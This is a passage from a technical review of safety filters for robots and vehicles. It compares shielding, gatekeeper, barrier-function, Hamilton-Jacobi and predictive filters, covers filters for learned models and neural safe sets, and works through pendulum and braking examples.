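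Model predictive shielding simulates the learned policy for one control step and the backup policy after that. If the simulated path breaks no constraint and ends in the terminal set, the filter lets the learned policy act for that step. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. In the wall example, if the learned policy proposed coasting at 10.5 m, shielding would brake fully even though 2.5 m/s² would be enough, because it can only switch between the two policies.

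A backup control barrier function avoids the hard switch. Its value, h(x), is the smallest safety margin along the simulated backup path, including the margin by which the path ends inside the terminal set. In the wall example with full braking as the backup, h(x) is again the spare distance p − v²/10, but the filter computes it by simulation, without needing a formula. The filter then imposes the barrier condition at a series of points along the path and solves a quadratic program for the nearest acceptable action.

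Both designs evaluate the policy by what would happen if the backup took over almost immediately, which can rule out safe behaviour. For example, suppose a car at a level crossing has a backup policy of braking, and stopping on the rails counts as a failure. Every crossing includes a moment when braking would leave the car on the rails, so shielding never lets it start, even though it could safely drive on for two more seconds and brake on the far side.

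Gatekeeper removes this restriction by searching for when to switch to the backup. It simulates running the learned policy for various lengths of time, each followed by the backup, and looks for the longest that still ends safely. If any length above zero works, the learned policy keeps control.

This requires predicting what the policy will do, whereas shielding needs only its next action. A filter can run a neural network on predicted states without understanding how it works, but it cannot do the same with a human driver. Safety also depends on the predicted actions being carried out. A car already on the rails is safe only if it keeps driving, so the filter must either be able to rely on the policy to take the predicted actions or store them and replay them if the policy deviates.

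### Which of these filters intervenes least?

Kim, Menon and colleagues compare the filters by the set of states in which each leaves the policy's action unchanged. They prove that gatekeeper's set contains all of shielding's, provided that gatekeeper searches at least one control step ahead. This is because shielding tests a switch after one step, and gatekeeper tests that switch among others.

The result for backup barrier functions is weaker. If the barrier filter leaves the policy's action unchanged at a state and at all nearby states in its safe set, gatekeeper also leaves the action unchanged at that state. From there the policy can run uncorrected for a short time, and the barrier filter's guarantee implies that the backup still works from the state the system reaches, so gatekeeper has a valid switching time. This argument fails at the edge of the region where the barrier filter is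 inactive, so the theorem does not cover every state. The review also does not prove any ranking between shielding and backup barriers.

These results apply to single decisions. Once two filters act differently, they face different states, so the theorems do not show that gatekeeper intervenes less over a whole journey. The second proof also assumes that gatekeeper can test arbitrarily short stretches, but the practical version tests only stretches whose lengths are multiples of the control step.

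The differences were large in simulation. In one task, a robot shared a corridor with a faster obstacle that filled the corridor's whole width and kept returning. The corridor had one side pocket where the robot could hide. The table shows averages over five runs of this task and of a highway drive in which the car's own lane was clear.

| Filter | Policy left alone, corridor | Reached the goal, corridor | Policy left alone, highway | Time per decision, corridor |
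|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 60.8% | 10.3 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% | 1.3 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% | 10.9 ms |

With shielding and the barrier function, the robot made no progress, retreating to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. Running gatekeeper's simulations in parallel cut its computation time to 1.3 milliseconds without changing its decisions. But gatekeeper behaves much like shielding if its search covers too short a period or tests too few switching times.

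A predictive filter with the same terminal set and a long enough horizon would accept every action that shielding or gatekeeper accepts, because a path that follows the policy and then the backup is a valid plan. This assumes that the solver finds a plan whenever one exists. Filters with a fixed backup can reject actions that the predictive filter would accept, but their calculation always finishes.

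### Barriers without a terminal set

All the designs so far need a terminal set, which can be hard to find for a complicated machine. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) does without one. Its method relies on the fact that any policy yields a valid barrier function, which is the smallest safety margin along the path the policy would follow forever. Following the policy can never lower this number, so there is always an action that meets the barrier condition. A poor policy gives a small safe set, but the states in that set are still safe.

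The simulation can't run forever, so it stops after a period T. The result is still valid if the smallest margin always occurs within that period, for instance because the policy brings the machine to rest by then. Otherwise the filter can be unsafe. In the earlier wall calculation, a one-second period gave a positive margin to the state 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s, even though a crash was already unavoidable. Too short a period here makes the safe set too large, whereas too short a horizon in a predictive filter with a terminal set makes it too small. In a simulation of a Segway, a five-second period led to failures, and ten seconds gave nearly the same safe set as thirty.

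Knoedler and colleagues' method is faster because its quadratic program stays the same size however long the simulation runs. They note that the time to solve a predictive filter's problem typically grows with the cube of the horizon.

To allow for disturbances, the filter repeats the simulation with many random disturbances, including extreme ones, and uses the worst result. This protects only against the sampled disturbances. On a small real quadcopter that had to avoid an obstacle, the filter used 64 samples and a five-second simulation and ran 100 times per second. It prevented collisions on all six test routes, while a version that didn't simulate disturbances collided on every route at the same gain. Building the barrier into a planner for a simulated one-fifth-scale off-road car reduced the crash rate from 80% to 9%.

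A single fallback policy can also be wrong for the situation. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, simulate a library of fallback policies in parallel and build a barrier from each. They tested this on a simulated hospital robot in narrow corridors, with 50 moving people and stretchers that filled the corridor and travelled slightly faster than the robot could. The library included stopping, reversing, swerving in twelve directions and entering nearby rooms. The robot reached its goal in 86 of 100 trials, against 14 for gatekeeper, the best of the filters with a single fallback. The scenario put those filters at a disadvantage because their only fallback was to retreat along the corridor, where the stretchers would catch up.

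The rule for choosing among the policies mattered as much as the library. The successful filter picked the policy whose barrier allowed the largest range of actions, then changed the proposed action as little as that barrier permitted. With the same library, a version that always picked the policy requiring the smallest immediate change reached the goal in only 1 of 100 trials. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues observed that this version tended to choose more restrictive constraints, which left the robot fewer options as conditions changed. Even with the better rule, 12 trials ended in a collision or without an acceptable action. The fallbacks had passed a 7.2-second simulation, but nothing ensured that any fallback would pass a new one when that time was up.

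## How do the three methods compare on the same problem?

Wabersich and colleagues ran all three kinds of filter, plus the simple switching filter, on one simulated inverted pendulum with the same sequence of proposed actions. Earlier sections used parts of this test. The results depended a lot on the size of each filter's safe set.

### The pendulum test

The pendulum is a 2 kg weight on a 1 m rod, with a motor at the base. Its angle from upright must stay within 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) and its speed within 0.6 radians per second. The motor can supply at most 3 N·m of torque in either direction. The policy proposes full torque for six seconds, reversing direction every two seconds, and then a gentle controller takes over.

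The motor can hold the pendulum still only up to about 0.15 radians, half the permitted angle, because holding it at an angle θ takes 20 sin θ N·m and the motor supplies at most 3 N·m. A pendulum at rest beyond that angle falls whatever the motor does. Under the small-angle approximation, the maximal safe set contains just under half of the permitted combinations of angle and speed.

| Filter | Share of permitted states in safe set | Torque | Work per decision | Total deviation from the proposals |
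|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 17% | Chatters | One formula | High |
| Hamilton-Jacobi | Almost half | Chatters less | Table lookup | Low |
| Barrier | 19% | Smooth, except where the proposal jumps | Small quadratic program | In between |
| Predictive, 2 steps | More than 23% | – | Short plan | Highest |
| Predictive, 20 steps | Slightly more than Hamilton-Jacobi | Smooth | One-second plan | Lowest |

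Each filter required different design work. For the switching filter, Wabersich and colleagues designed a standard controller for a linear model of the pendulum, chose an ellipse of states in which the controller never needed more than 3 N·m of torque, and checked by optimisation that it also worked for the real, nonlinear dynamics. The Hamilton-Jacobi filter needed a grid, a 2.5-second look-ahead, a buffer for numerical error and about a minute of computation. For the barrier, they chose the size of an ellipse and a gain of 0.2 by hand. This gain lets the barrier's value fall by at most about a fifth per second. The predictive filter needed only a small terminal ellipse, again from a linear model, but it required several orders of magnitude more computation during operation than the other filters.

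The 20-step predictive filter's safe set was slightly larger than the "maximal" one computed by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. No safe set can be larger than the true maximal one, but the Hamilton-Jacobi filter had a buffer of 0.02, which in effect tightened its limits to 0.28 radians and 0.58 radians per second. The predictive filter had no such buffer, although its model, which uses 0.05-second steps, is also approximate.

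### Why the longest plan changed the least

Wabersich and colleagues observe that the filters with the largest safe sets changed the proposals least. A small-angle calculation for a pendulum that starts upright and at rest shows why.

During the first push, the pendulum leans over until it reaches the edge of the safe set, where the filter has to hold it. Holding it at an angle θ takes 20 sin θ N·m against the push, so the applied torque differs from the proposed one by 3 + 20 sin θ N·m. The switching filter holds the pendulum at 0.068 radians and deviates by 4.4 N·m. The 20-step filter's larger safe set is a disadvantage during this push, because the pendulum leans to about 0.147 radians and holding it there requires a deviation of 5.9 N·m.

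The advantage comes when the push reverses. The pendulum is then leaning against the new push, and gravity almost cancels that push, so the pendulum tips over slowly. The filter doesn't have to override the policy until the pendulum reaches the opposite edge. Getting there takes about 1.4 seconds of the two-second push with the 20-step filter, but only 0.3 seconds with the switching filter.

The two-step filter does worst because it can plan only a tenth of a second ahead. It holds the pendulum at about 0.10 radians, where holding it takes more torque than at the switching filter's edge, and it gains only about half a second when the push reverses. Its safe set is larger than the switching filter's, so size alone does not determine the ranking.

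The ideal filter has a large advantage because it has all the proposals in advance. Wabersich and colleagues found the practical filters fairly similar to one another compared with their gap from the ideal. The ideal filter first opposes the initial push, so the pendulum leans against it. Gravity and the push then nearly cancel, and the pendulum tips slowly across, reaching the other side just as the push reverses. By the same calculation, the total correction is about 2 N·m·s (torque difference multiplied by time). A filter that waits at the edge of its safe set uses 8 to 11 N·m·s during the first push alone.

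Even with the proposals known, the filter would have to keep correcting this plan on a real machine. Near the balance point, a small error in the angle grows about 560-fold in two seconds, so an error of a thousandth of a radian would be enough to tip the pendulum past its limit.

### What a two-variable simulation leaves out

The simulation had no disturbances, used exact state measurements and tested only one sequence of proposals. It also used only one set of tuning choices, which matters most for the barrier filter. That filter's safe set was small because its ellipse was picked by hand, not because of a limit of the method. Wabersich and colleagues cite a comparison in which barriers built from a well-designed backup policy had safe sets close to the maximal one.

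The pendulum is also too small to show the problems that grow with the size of the system. It has only two variables, so the grid was small, and planning time did not matter because the simulation could pause until the solver finished.

*Shield-Loco* (2026), a paper on filters for learned walking policies, describes the difficulty each method has with legged robots. The full model of the body has too many variables for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Barrier filters have worked on legged robots, but with simplified models. A predictive filter needs a terminal set of states from which the robot can recover, and this set is extremely hard to describe for walking in general. The predictive filter did best on the pendulum, where the terminal set was easy to find, but finding one may be the hardest part of using the method on other systems.

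### What each method assumes

The table lists what a designer must supply for each method and what happens if an assumption is wrong. All three methods also need the current state.

| | Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Control barrier function | Predictive safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of dynamics | Any known, well-behaved dynamics, with up to about six variables on a grid | Known; the action must enter linearly to give a quadratic program | Any known dynamics the solver can handle |
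| Disturbance bound | Part of the value function | Part of the barrier condition; h usually has to change too | Tightens the limits along the plan |
| Actuator limits | Part of the calculation | Need a separate check throughout the safe set | Part of every plan |
| Offline computation | Grows exponentially with the number of variables | Small if h comes from a formula, large for an automated search | Small: only a terminal set |
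| Online computation | Look up a value and its gradient | One small optimisation | Optimise a whole plan |
| Found by hand | Safety margin, grid and buffer | h and α | Terminal set, horizon and tightening |
| When an assumption breaks | Still returns an action, but may act too late | May find no acceptable action | May find no plan |

The online problems also differ in how reliably a computer can solve them. According to Schoellig and colleagues, the predictive filter's problem is a quadratic program if the dynamics are linear and the limits and terminal set have flat sides. With nonlinear dynamics, the problem is not convex, so a solver can miss a valid plan. A barrier filter's problem can also be nonconvex in discrete time, but it covers only one step.

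The last row of the table matters because a filter that finds no acceptable action still has to send a command to the motors. The barrier filters in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) relax the barrier condition and keep the actuator limits fixed.

In this case, the simulated filter in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) instead applies the proposed acceleration, cut back to the actuator limits. This is a poor choice for a black-box policy, because it gives control back to the policy just when the filter can no longer guarantee safety. Full braking or another fixed fallback would at least not depend on the policy.

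### Value functions as barriers

Several approaches combine the methods so that one compensates for a weakness in another. The Hamilton-Jacobi reachability controller never lets the safety margin shrink, so filters usually apply it only at the edge of the safe set. Barrier functions instead let the system approach the edge gradually.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, put the gradual approach into the reachability calculation. Their control barrier-value function is

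B_γ(x, t) = the best guaranteed value of min over s from t to T of e^{γ(s−t)} g(x(s)),

where g is the safety margin and the controller plays against the worst disturbance, as before. With γ = 0, this is the ordinary value function. A positive γ gives future margins more weight, so the margin can shrink for a while without lowering the minimum.

The exponential factor is always positive, so it never changes the sign of the margin. B_γ is therefore zero or more in exactly the same states as V, and the safe set is still the maximal one. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation gains one term, γB:

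0 = min { g − B, ∂B/∂t + max over u in U of min over w in W of ∇B · f + γB }.

The second expression contains the barrier condition with α(B) = γB. Because the calculation includes the actuator limits, Choi and colleagues prove that the quadratic program has a solution wherever B has a gradient. The action and the disturbance must both enter the dynamics linearly.

In the wall example, with the ordinary value function as the barrier and a gain of 1, the filter first corrects a vehicle coasting at 10 m/s when it is 20 m from the wall. With the barrier-value function, γ = 1 and a long horizon, the filter lets the vehicle coast until it is about 12.1 m away, then brakes fully for about 1.4 seconds and eases off over the last 3 m. This filter intervenes later but less gently, because only full braking meets the condition during those 1.4 seconds.

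Tonkens and Herbert show that a designer can avoid this tightness by using a larger γ in the filter than in the calculation. The condition then permits more actions, and the safe set stays invariant. They compute the function with γ = 0 and choose the filter's γ to suit the task.

Choi and colleagues tested their filter in two simulations. In one, a point mass had to reach a target near the edge of its safe set despite a disturbance. It reached the target with γ = 0.5 but not with γ = 0.2 or 0. In the other, a car moving at a fixed speed steered around an obstacle more smoothly with their filter than with the least restrictive filter, and it still reached its goal in time.

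The car reached its goal with a filter that guaranteed safety only for a fixed period, but not with a barrier that guaranteed it forever. A fixed-period guarantee is useful if another controller takes over when it ends, as when a walking robot puts its foot down.

*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) mentions another advantage of reachability over a plain barrier function: it accounts for future motion, which makes the filter less short-sighted.

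A designer can smooth the filter without a barrier function by having it choose the acceptable action closest to the proposed one, as in the rocket example. Borquez and colleagues also tried such filters on a real wheeled robot.

### Repairing a barrier by reachability

Designers often have a barrier that is nearly right. Tonkens and Herbert's method starts the reachability calculation from such a candidate. The calculation removes any unsafe states the candidate includes and, if the candidate leaves out too many safe ones, can add some back.

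The method can run while the machine is operating because an unfinished result is never less safe than the candidate. After each pass, every state in the current safe set is in either the true maximal safe set or the candidate's set. A safe candidate therefore stays safe throughout the calculation. If the candidate is unsafe, it improves, but the filter has no permanent guarantee of safety until the calculation converges.

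In their cruise-control simulation, the candidate barrier came from a stopping-distance formula that ignored air and rolling resistance. This made it safe, because resistance helps the car slow down, but too cautious at high speed. The refined barrier let the car hold its desired speed of 24 m/s for longer before it slowed for the vehicle ahead. When the researchers stopped the calculation early, the version that started from the candidate was safe. An ordinary reachability calculation was not, because it begins with every state that is not yet a failure and has to remove the unsafe ones.

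In a simulation of a drone moving in a vertical plane, Tonkens and Herbert derived the candidate barrier from a linear model, as engineers often do. This barrier let the drone crash in one task and kept it from reaching a safe goal in another. The refined barrier solved both problems. To save memory, they left the horizontal position and speed out of the calculation, which reduced the model from six variables to four. They could do this because the only obstacles were the floor and the ceiling.

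### Bringing a predictive filter back after a violation

When an unexpectedly strong gust leaves a predictive filter without a valid plan, the filter can switch to soft limits, which a plan can exceed for a penalty. The slack, ξ, is the amount by which a plan exceeds a limit. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems, a large enough penalty proportional to the slack ensures that the filter exceeds its limits only when no plan can satisfy them.

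But allowing slack may not bring the machine back within its limits. Suppose a plan exceeds a limit four steps from now. At the next time step, the rest of that plan is still available and exceeds the limit by the same amount three steps ahead, so nothing in the problem forces the total violation to fall.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, make two changes that do force it to fall. Write the constraint set as c(x) ≤ 0. Before choosing an action, their filter finds the smallest weighted amount of slack that any plan needs:

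h_PB(x) = min ( a ξ_N + ‖ξ₀‖ + … + ‖ξ_{N−1}‖ )

subject to the dynamics, the actuator limits, and

c(x_i) ≤ −Δ_i + ξ_i for i = 0, …, N−1, and h_f(x_N) ≤ ξ_N.

The first change is the tightening Δ_i, which starts at zero and grows along the plan, by 0.005 per step in one example. Suppose a plan needs slack of 0.02 at step 4. The state predicted for that step becomes step 3 of the next plan, where the limit is looser by 0.005, so it needs slack of only 0.015.

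The second change concerns plans that cannot reach the terminal set in time. The terminal condition uses a barrier function h_f, which is zero or negative inside its safe set, the opposite of the usual sign convention. In a region around that set, some allowed action can always reduce h_f. If the weight a is large enough, this reduction outweighs any new violation at the end of the plan.

Together, the two changes make h_PB fall at every step until it reaches zero, provided that the machine starts within a recovery region and no further disturbance arrives. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that h_PB is a discrete-time barrier function, again with the opposite sign. It is zero where a plan without violations exists and positive elsewhere. The filter first computes the minimum slack, then solves a second problem to find the action closest to the policy's proposal among those that need no more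 slack than this minimum. The first problem depends only on the state, so the filter can solve it while the policy is still computing its proposal.

In simulation, a car with a target speed of 5 m/s was supposed to stay within 2 m of the centre line. The plan covered 50 steps of 0.05 seconds. The car returned to the safe set from every tested starting state at the extremes of the recovery region. This recovery method requires tighter limits, which make the safe set slightly smaller, and a second optimisation at each step.

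Recovery helps when a car strays over a lane marking, but not when crossing the limit is itself the accident, as it is with a wall. For a wall, the designer has to place the soft limit far enough away that the expected violations end before contact.

A predictive filter may also react too slowly to small disturbances between plans. Wabersich and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that uses two filters to place its feet on safe footholds. A predictive filter plans the motion, and a faster barrier filter corrects it between plans. Both filters use the same barrier conditions, so the corrections do not conflict with the plan.

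## What is guaranteed when the model or the safe set is learned?

The guarantees so far rely on dynamics that an engineer has written down and on a safe set derived from them. The engineer can instead learn either one from data. The methods already described still apply to learned dynamics if the engineer can bound the model's error and treat it as a disturbance. Learning the safe set directly, usually as a neural network, provides no such bound, so the engineer has to check the network separately. In both cases the filter still needs the exact state.

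### Bounding the error of a learned model

Let m(x, u) be the learned model and e(x, u) its error, so the true dynamics are f = m + e. The filter needs a set that is certain, or at least very likely, to contain the error at every state and action it might evaluate. Wabersich and colleagues distinguish deterministic, robust and probabilistic ways of learning a model. A deterministic method, such as an ordinary curve fit, provides m but no bound on e.

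Set-membership estimation, a robust method, keeps every model that agrees with the data and a prior assumption, and the filter has to be safe for all of them. The assumption is often a Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how much the dynamics can differ between nearby states. If an action in state x_i changed the state at rate v_i, the same action in state x changes it at a rate within L‖x − x_i‖ of v_i.

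Suppose the braking deceleration of the vehicle in the wall example depends on its speed in an unknown way. Engineers measure 5 m/s² in a test at 10 m/s and assume that the deceleration changes by at most 0.1 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed. In the worst case consistent with the test, the deceleration is only 4 m/s² at 20 m/s and just before standstill. The vehicle then needs 44.6 m to stop from 20 m/s, compared with 40 m at a constant 5 m/s². If a second test at 20 m/s also gives 5 m/s², the worst-case stopping distance falls to 42.4 m.

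This bound is guaranteed to hold if the measurements are exact and the assumed constant is right. Data alone can't confirm the constant, because the function may be steeper between the measurements. A patch of ice, for example, changes the braking power almost instantly.

A Gaussian process gives a probabilistic bound. It treats the unknown function as random and uses a kernel, a formula for how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. At each input z, which combines a state and an action, it computes an estimate m(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) that grows with distance from the data. For example, suppose the standard deviation is 1 m/s² before any test, and the kernel is a common bell-shaped one with a width of 10 m/s. After one exact braking test at 10 m/s, the standard deviation is 0.47 m/s² at 15 m/s, 0.80 at 20 m/s and 0.99 at 30 m/s, where the test has almost no influence.

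To turn the standard deviation into a bound, Wabersich and Zeilinger point to a 2017 theorem by Chowdhury and Gopalan. With probability at least 1 − δ, it gives

|f(z) − m(z)| ≤ β σ(z) for every z at once, with β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Here R describes the size of the measurement noise, and γ is the most information that the given number of measurements could provide about the function. B is an upper bound on the function's norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This norm approximately measures how rough the function is relative to the kernel. The engineer has to supply B, just as they have to supply L for set-membership estimation.

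The three kinds of filter use an error bound in different ways. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability lets the adversary choose any error within it. A barrier filter allows for the largest drop in h that the error could cause. If b(x, u) is the largest possible size of the error, the barrier condition becomes

∇h · m(x, u) − ‖∇h‖ b(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Since b usually depends on the action, the condition may no longer be linear, and the filter then needs a more general solver than a quadratic-program solver. A predictive filter tightens the limits along its plan and can also reject plans that enter regions where the bound is large.

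### Expanding a tiltrotor's safe set

Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*, use a Lipschitz constant to compute a safe set without fitting a model at all. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability normally needs the largest value of ∇V · f over all allowed actions. They replace it with

max over i of ( ∇V · v_i − L ‖x − x_i‖ ‖∇V‖ ),

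where i runs over the recorded data. For each recorded action, the expression in brackets is the worst effect the action could have on V in state x, given its effect in state x_i. The maximum then picks the action with the best worst case. This number never exceeds the true one, so the computed value function never exceeds the true value function, and every state in the computed safe set is safe.

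They tested the method on a simulated XV-15, an aircraft that tilts its rotors forward to change from hovering to cruising. The state was airspeed, flight path angle and rotor tilt, and the method had no formula for how airspeed and flight path angle change. The flight path had to stay within 15 degrees of horizontal, and the airspeed had to stay above a minimum that rose from 5 m/s near hover to 50 m/s in cruise.

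The first safe set was a small region around steady flight conditions in which a standard controller was known to work. The aircraft made 50 one-second flights in the first round and 20 in each later round. Its control inputs were partly random, and a filter based on the current safe set was applied during the flights. The new data enlarged the safe set for the next round. After 20 rounds, it covered 51.6% of the true safe set's volume, and no flight had broken the limits.

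Each round took about 40 minutes on a powerful graphics card, even with only three state variables. The calculation assumes exact measurements of the rates of change. The Lipschitz constants came from existing XV-15 flight data, and engineers testing a new aircraft would not have such data.

In a linear system, every trajectory is a weighted sum of short pieces of one recorded trajectory, if the recording is varied enough. Bajelani and van Heusden (2024) use this fact in *From Raw Data to Safety* to build a predictive filter that plans directly with recorded data. The filter works even if the actuators respond after an unknown delay, but its derivation assumes noise-free measurements.

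### A predictive filter with a chosen probability of safety

An earlier section described how Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter tightens its limits and shortens its horizon. Its guarantee is

Pr( x_k ∈ X and u_k ∈ U for all k ≥ 0 ) ≥ p,

where the designer chooses p. The probability covers the whole run, which is a much stronger requirement than the same probability at each step. A machine that is safe with probability 99.9% at each of 1,000 independent steps has only a 37% chance of completing them all safely, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. At ten steps per second, that run lasts 100 seconds. To achieve 99.9% over the whole run, the chance of failure at each step would have to be about one in a million.

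Wabersich and Zeilinger's guarantee can cover a run of any length because the uncertainty is about unknown parameters that stay fixed, such as a pendulum's friction. The region estimated from the data contains the true parameters with probability p. If it does, the error bound is correct at every step, so the risk does not build up over time. This reasoning doesn't work for random noise that is drawn anew at each step. For example, if wind gusts have no maximum strength, one will eventually exceed any fixed margin.

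The filter also limits how far its plans may stray from the data. At each planned step, it computes the set of plausible model errors for that state and action. The whole set must fit within a preset limit, which tightens along the plan like the other limits. A plan through poorly known states fails this test even if the model predicts no accident. As the machine collects data, the set of plausible errors shrinks and more plans pass.

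The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- The true dynamics belong to the chosen family of models, and the probabilities assigned to the parameters before seeing any data are right.
- The set of plausible errors changes gradually from one state to the next.
- Some feedback rule can steer the machine back towards a planned path.
- The terminal set is safe for the real machine.
- The filter can find a valid plan at the start.

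The first assumption is the hardest to check. For example, a model family without a term for dry friction may give a narrow error set that does not contain the true error.

In their swing-up simulation, the pendulum had to reach upright, at 180 degrees, without passing 185. The model was a regression on nine powers of the angle, speed and torque, and the initial data covered only positions near the bottom. The pendulum reached the top after eight attempts, or 30 seconds, without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning method broke the limits.

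However, the simulation did not test a high value of p. Its error set extended only one standard deviation in each direction, and a normally distributed error exceeds that about a third of the time.

### Neural networks as models

Gaussian processes become slow with large datasets, so researchers who model complicated machines often train several neural networks on the same data instead. Each network predicts the next state and the size of the random noise. Where the networks disagree, the data are probably too sparse.

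Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, build a predictive filter from such an ensemble. For each state variable, they calculate

noise variance / (noise variance + variance between the networks).

The ratio is close to 1 where the networks agree and close to 0 where they differ widely. The filter accepts a plan only if the average ratio stays above a threshold along the whole plan.

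The predicted tube around a plan provably contains every state the real system could reach if, wherever the ratio is high enough, the networks have no systematic error and do not underestimate the noise. Agreement between the networks doesn't show that these conditions hold, because networks trained on the same data can share the same mistake. In 100,000 simulated runs of a cart balancing a pole, every path stayed inside the tube, but the researchers gave the filter the constants that the proof requires.

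Those constants are often unknown. In their learning experiments, Frauenknecht and colleagues used a simpler formula for the tube and left out the feedback correction, which they acknowledge breaks the guarantee. The filter still allowed fewer violations than an earlier ensemble filter on a pendulum, a cart and pole, and a drone with 12 state variables, but the optimisation was too slow for real-time use.

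*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes a related method that trains a filter in advance instead of planning at each step. The filter learns to avoid both failures and regions where the model is uncertain, and it becomes less restrictive as data shrink those regions.

### Learning the safe set directly

A network can also learn the value function or barrier. Self-supervised training, as in DeepReach, needs no examples with known answers, because the network's error can be measured with the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Kim and colleagues write the value function for their three-car problem as the safety margin plus the product of the remaining time and the network's output, which makes it exact at the final time.

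The training loss for a neural barrier usually penalises three errors at sampled states: a negative value in a state labelled safe, a positive value in a failure state, and a value that falls too fast under every action.

Adversarial reinforcement learning needs no formula for the dynamics. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, train a network to estimate a state-action value,

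Q(x, u, w) = min { g(x), V(f(x, u, w)) },

which is the smallest safety margin if the machine takes action u under disturbance w and does its best afterwards. Another network learns the action that makes Q largest, and a third learns the disturbance that makes it smallest. A simulator supplies the next state after each action.

The filter then picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

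min over w in W of Q(x, u, w) ≥ β(V(x)),

where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r. With exact values, a suitable action exists at every state in the safe set, because the fallback's action makes the left side equal to V(x).

In the wall example, with time steps of 0.1 s and β(r) = 0.9r, V is 4 m when the distance to the wall is 14 m and the speed is 10 m/s, so Q must be at least 3.6 m. Coasting gives a Q of only 3 m, and the mildest acceptable action is braking at about 3 m/s². The barrier filter described earlier gives the same braking but needs a formula for how braking affects the motion, while this filter only has to evaluate its networks.

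Oh and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, against an adversary trained to make it fall. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with this filter, in 38% with a least restrictive filter, and in 16% without a filter. The smoother filter probably did better because it starts correcting before the robot reaches the boundary, where a small error in the learned values matters most.

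"Unknown dynamics" here means only that nobody has to write the equations down. Training still needs a simulator in which the robot can fall many times, and the guarantee covers the real robot only if its differences from the simulator fit within the disturbance bound. The filter may also accept an unsafe action if the learned adversary fails to find the worst disturbance.

*Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a later filter of this kind, which had to help a four-legged robot jump a 25 cm gap and stay upright afterwards. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the robot would never fall from a state inside the filter's safe set, but they state that their theorems do not automatically carry over to learned values. With learned values, the robot jumped the gap and stayed safe in 86.9% of 1,000 simulated attempts, under pushes of up to 30 newtons.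 It also made the jump on real hardware.

### Why a small training error is not enough

Training measures a network's error at sampled states, but a safety guarantee must hold at every state. Samples can miss a dangerous region when there are many state variables. With nine variables, a region that spans 21.5% of the range of each variable fills only about a millionth of the total volume. Three million random samples still have a 5% chance of all missing it.

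The average error can also be low even when the errors in a few states are large. For example, a learned value function for the wall that is off by 1 cm on average could be exact in 99% of states and overestimate the spare distance by 1 m in the rest. The policy may reach those states on every run, especially if it learned with the filter in place and gets higher rewards where the filter fails to intervene.

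Kim and colleagues compared two kinds of network on their three-car problem by using each in a barrier filter and simulating runs from many states. A standard neural barrier wrongly labelled a state safe in 28–31% of the runs, depending on the gain, compared with 0.8–2.2% for the network trained on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. The two networks took about the same time to train.

### Verifying a network formally

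A verification program can check a network over whole regions instead of single states. For example, if a learned barrier equals 0.5 at one state and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, it is positive everywhere within a distance of 0.25. The program divides the state space into small regions and calculates such a bound for each. If a bound is too loose to show whether the required condition holds, the program divides that region further. It stops when it has proved the condition everywhere or found a state that violates it. Engineers can add that state to the training data.

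The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of variables, as it does for the grids in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses a formally verified network as a filter. The filter predicts the next state with the known dynamics and accepts the proposed action if the network labels that state safe. Otherwise it applies a backup policy. The proof that the backup policy keeps the system in the safe set assumes that a neural-network approximation of the motion is exact. The paper suggests adding a margin to cover the approximation error.

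Proving how a system will behave requires some description of its dynamics, even if training the filter did not. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a filter without a model, but then uses the system's linear dynamics to certify it.

### Statistical bounds from sampled states

Sampling can support a weaker claim about how often the network wrongly labels a state safe. If n randomly chosen states labelled safe all turn out to be safe, then with confidence 1 − η the share of safe labels that are wrong is below ln(1/η)/n. For example, about 3,000 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that this share is below 0.1%.

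Conformal prediction uses such samples to correct the network. Kim and colleagues simulated the learned safe policy from 3 million starting states and compared the network's prediction with the smallest distance between the cars in each run. They used the differences to calculate a correction δ and treated a state as safe only if its predicted value exceeded δ. They chose δ for a confidence between 98.5% and 99.5%.

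After the correction, none of the tested runs began in a state wrongly labelled safe. But the share of runs that began in a safe state labelled unsafe rose from zero to between 7% and 16%, so the filter would intervene more often than necessary.

The confidence level applies to starting states drawn at random in the same way as the samples, not to the states that a particular policy visits. It is also not the probability that a whole run is safe.

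### Certifying safety under random noise

For random noise, a stochastic barrier certificate can bound the risk over a whole run. It is a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 in every failure state, and rises by no more than c per step on average. The probability of failure within N steps is then at most

B(x₀) + cN.

With B(x₀) = 0.01 and c = 0.00001, the risk over 1,000 steps is at most 2%. If c is zero, the bound stays at 1% however long the run lasts.

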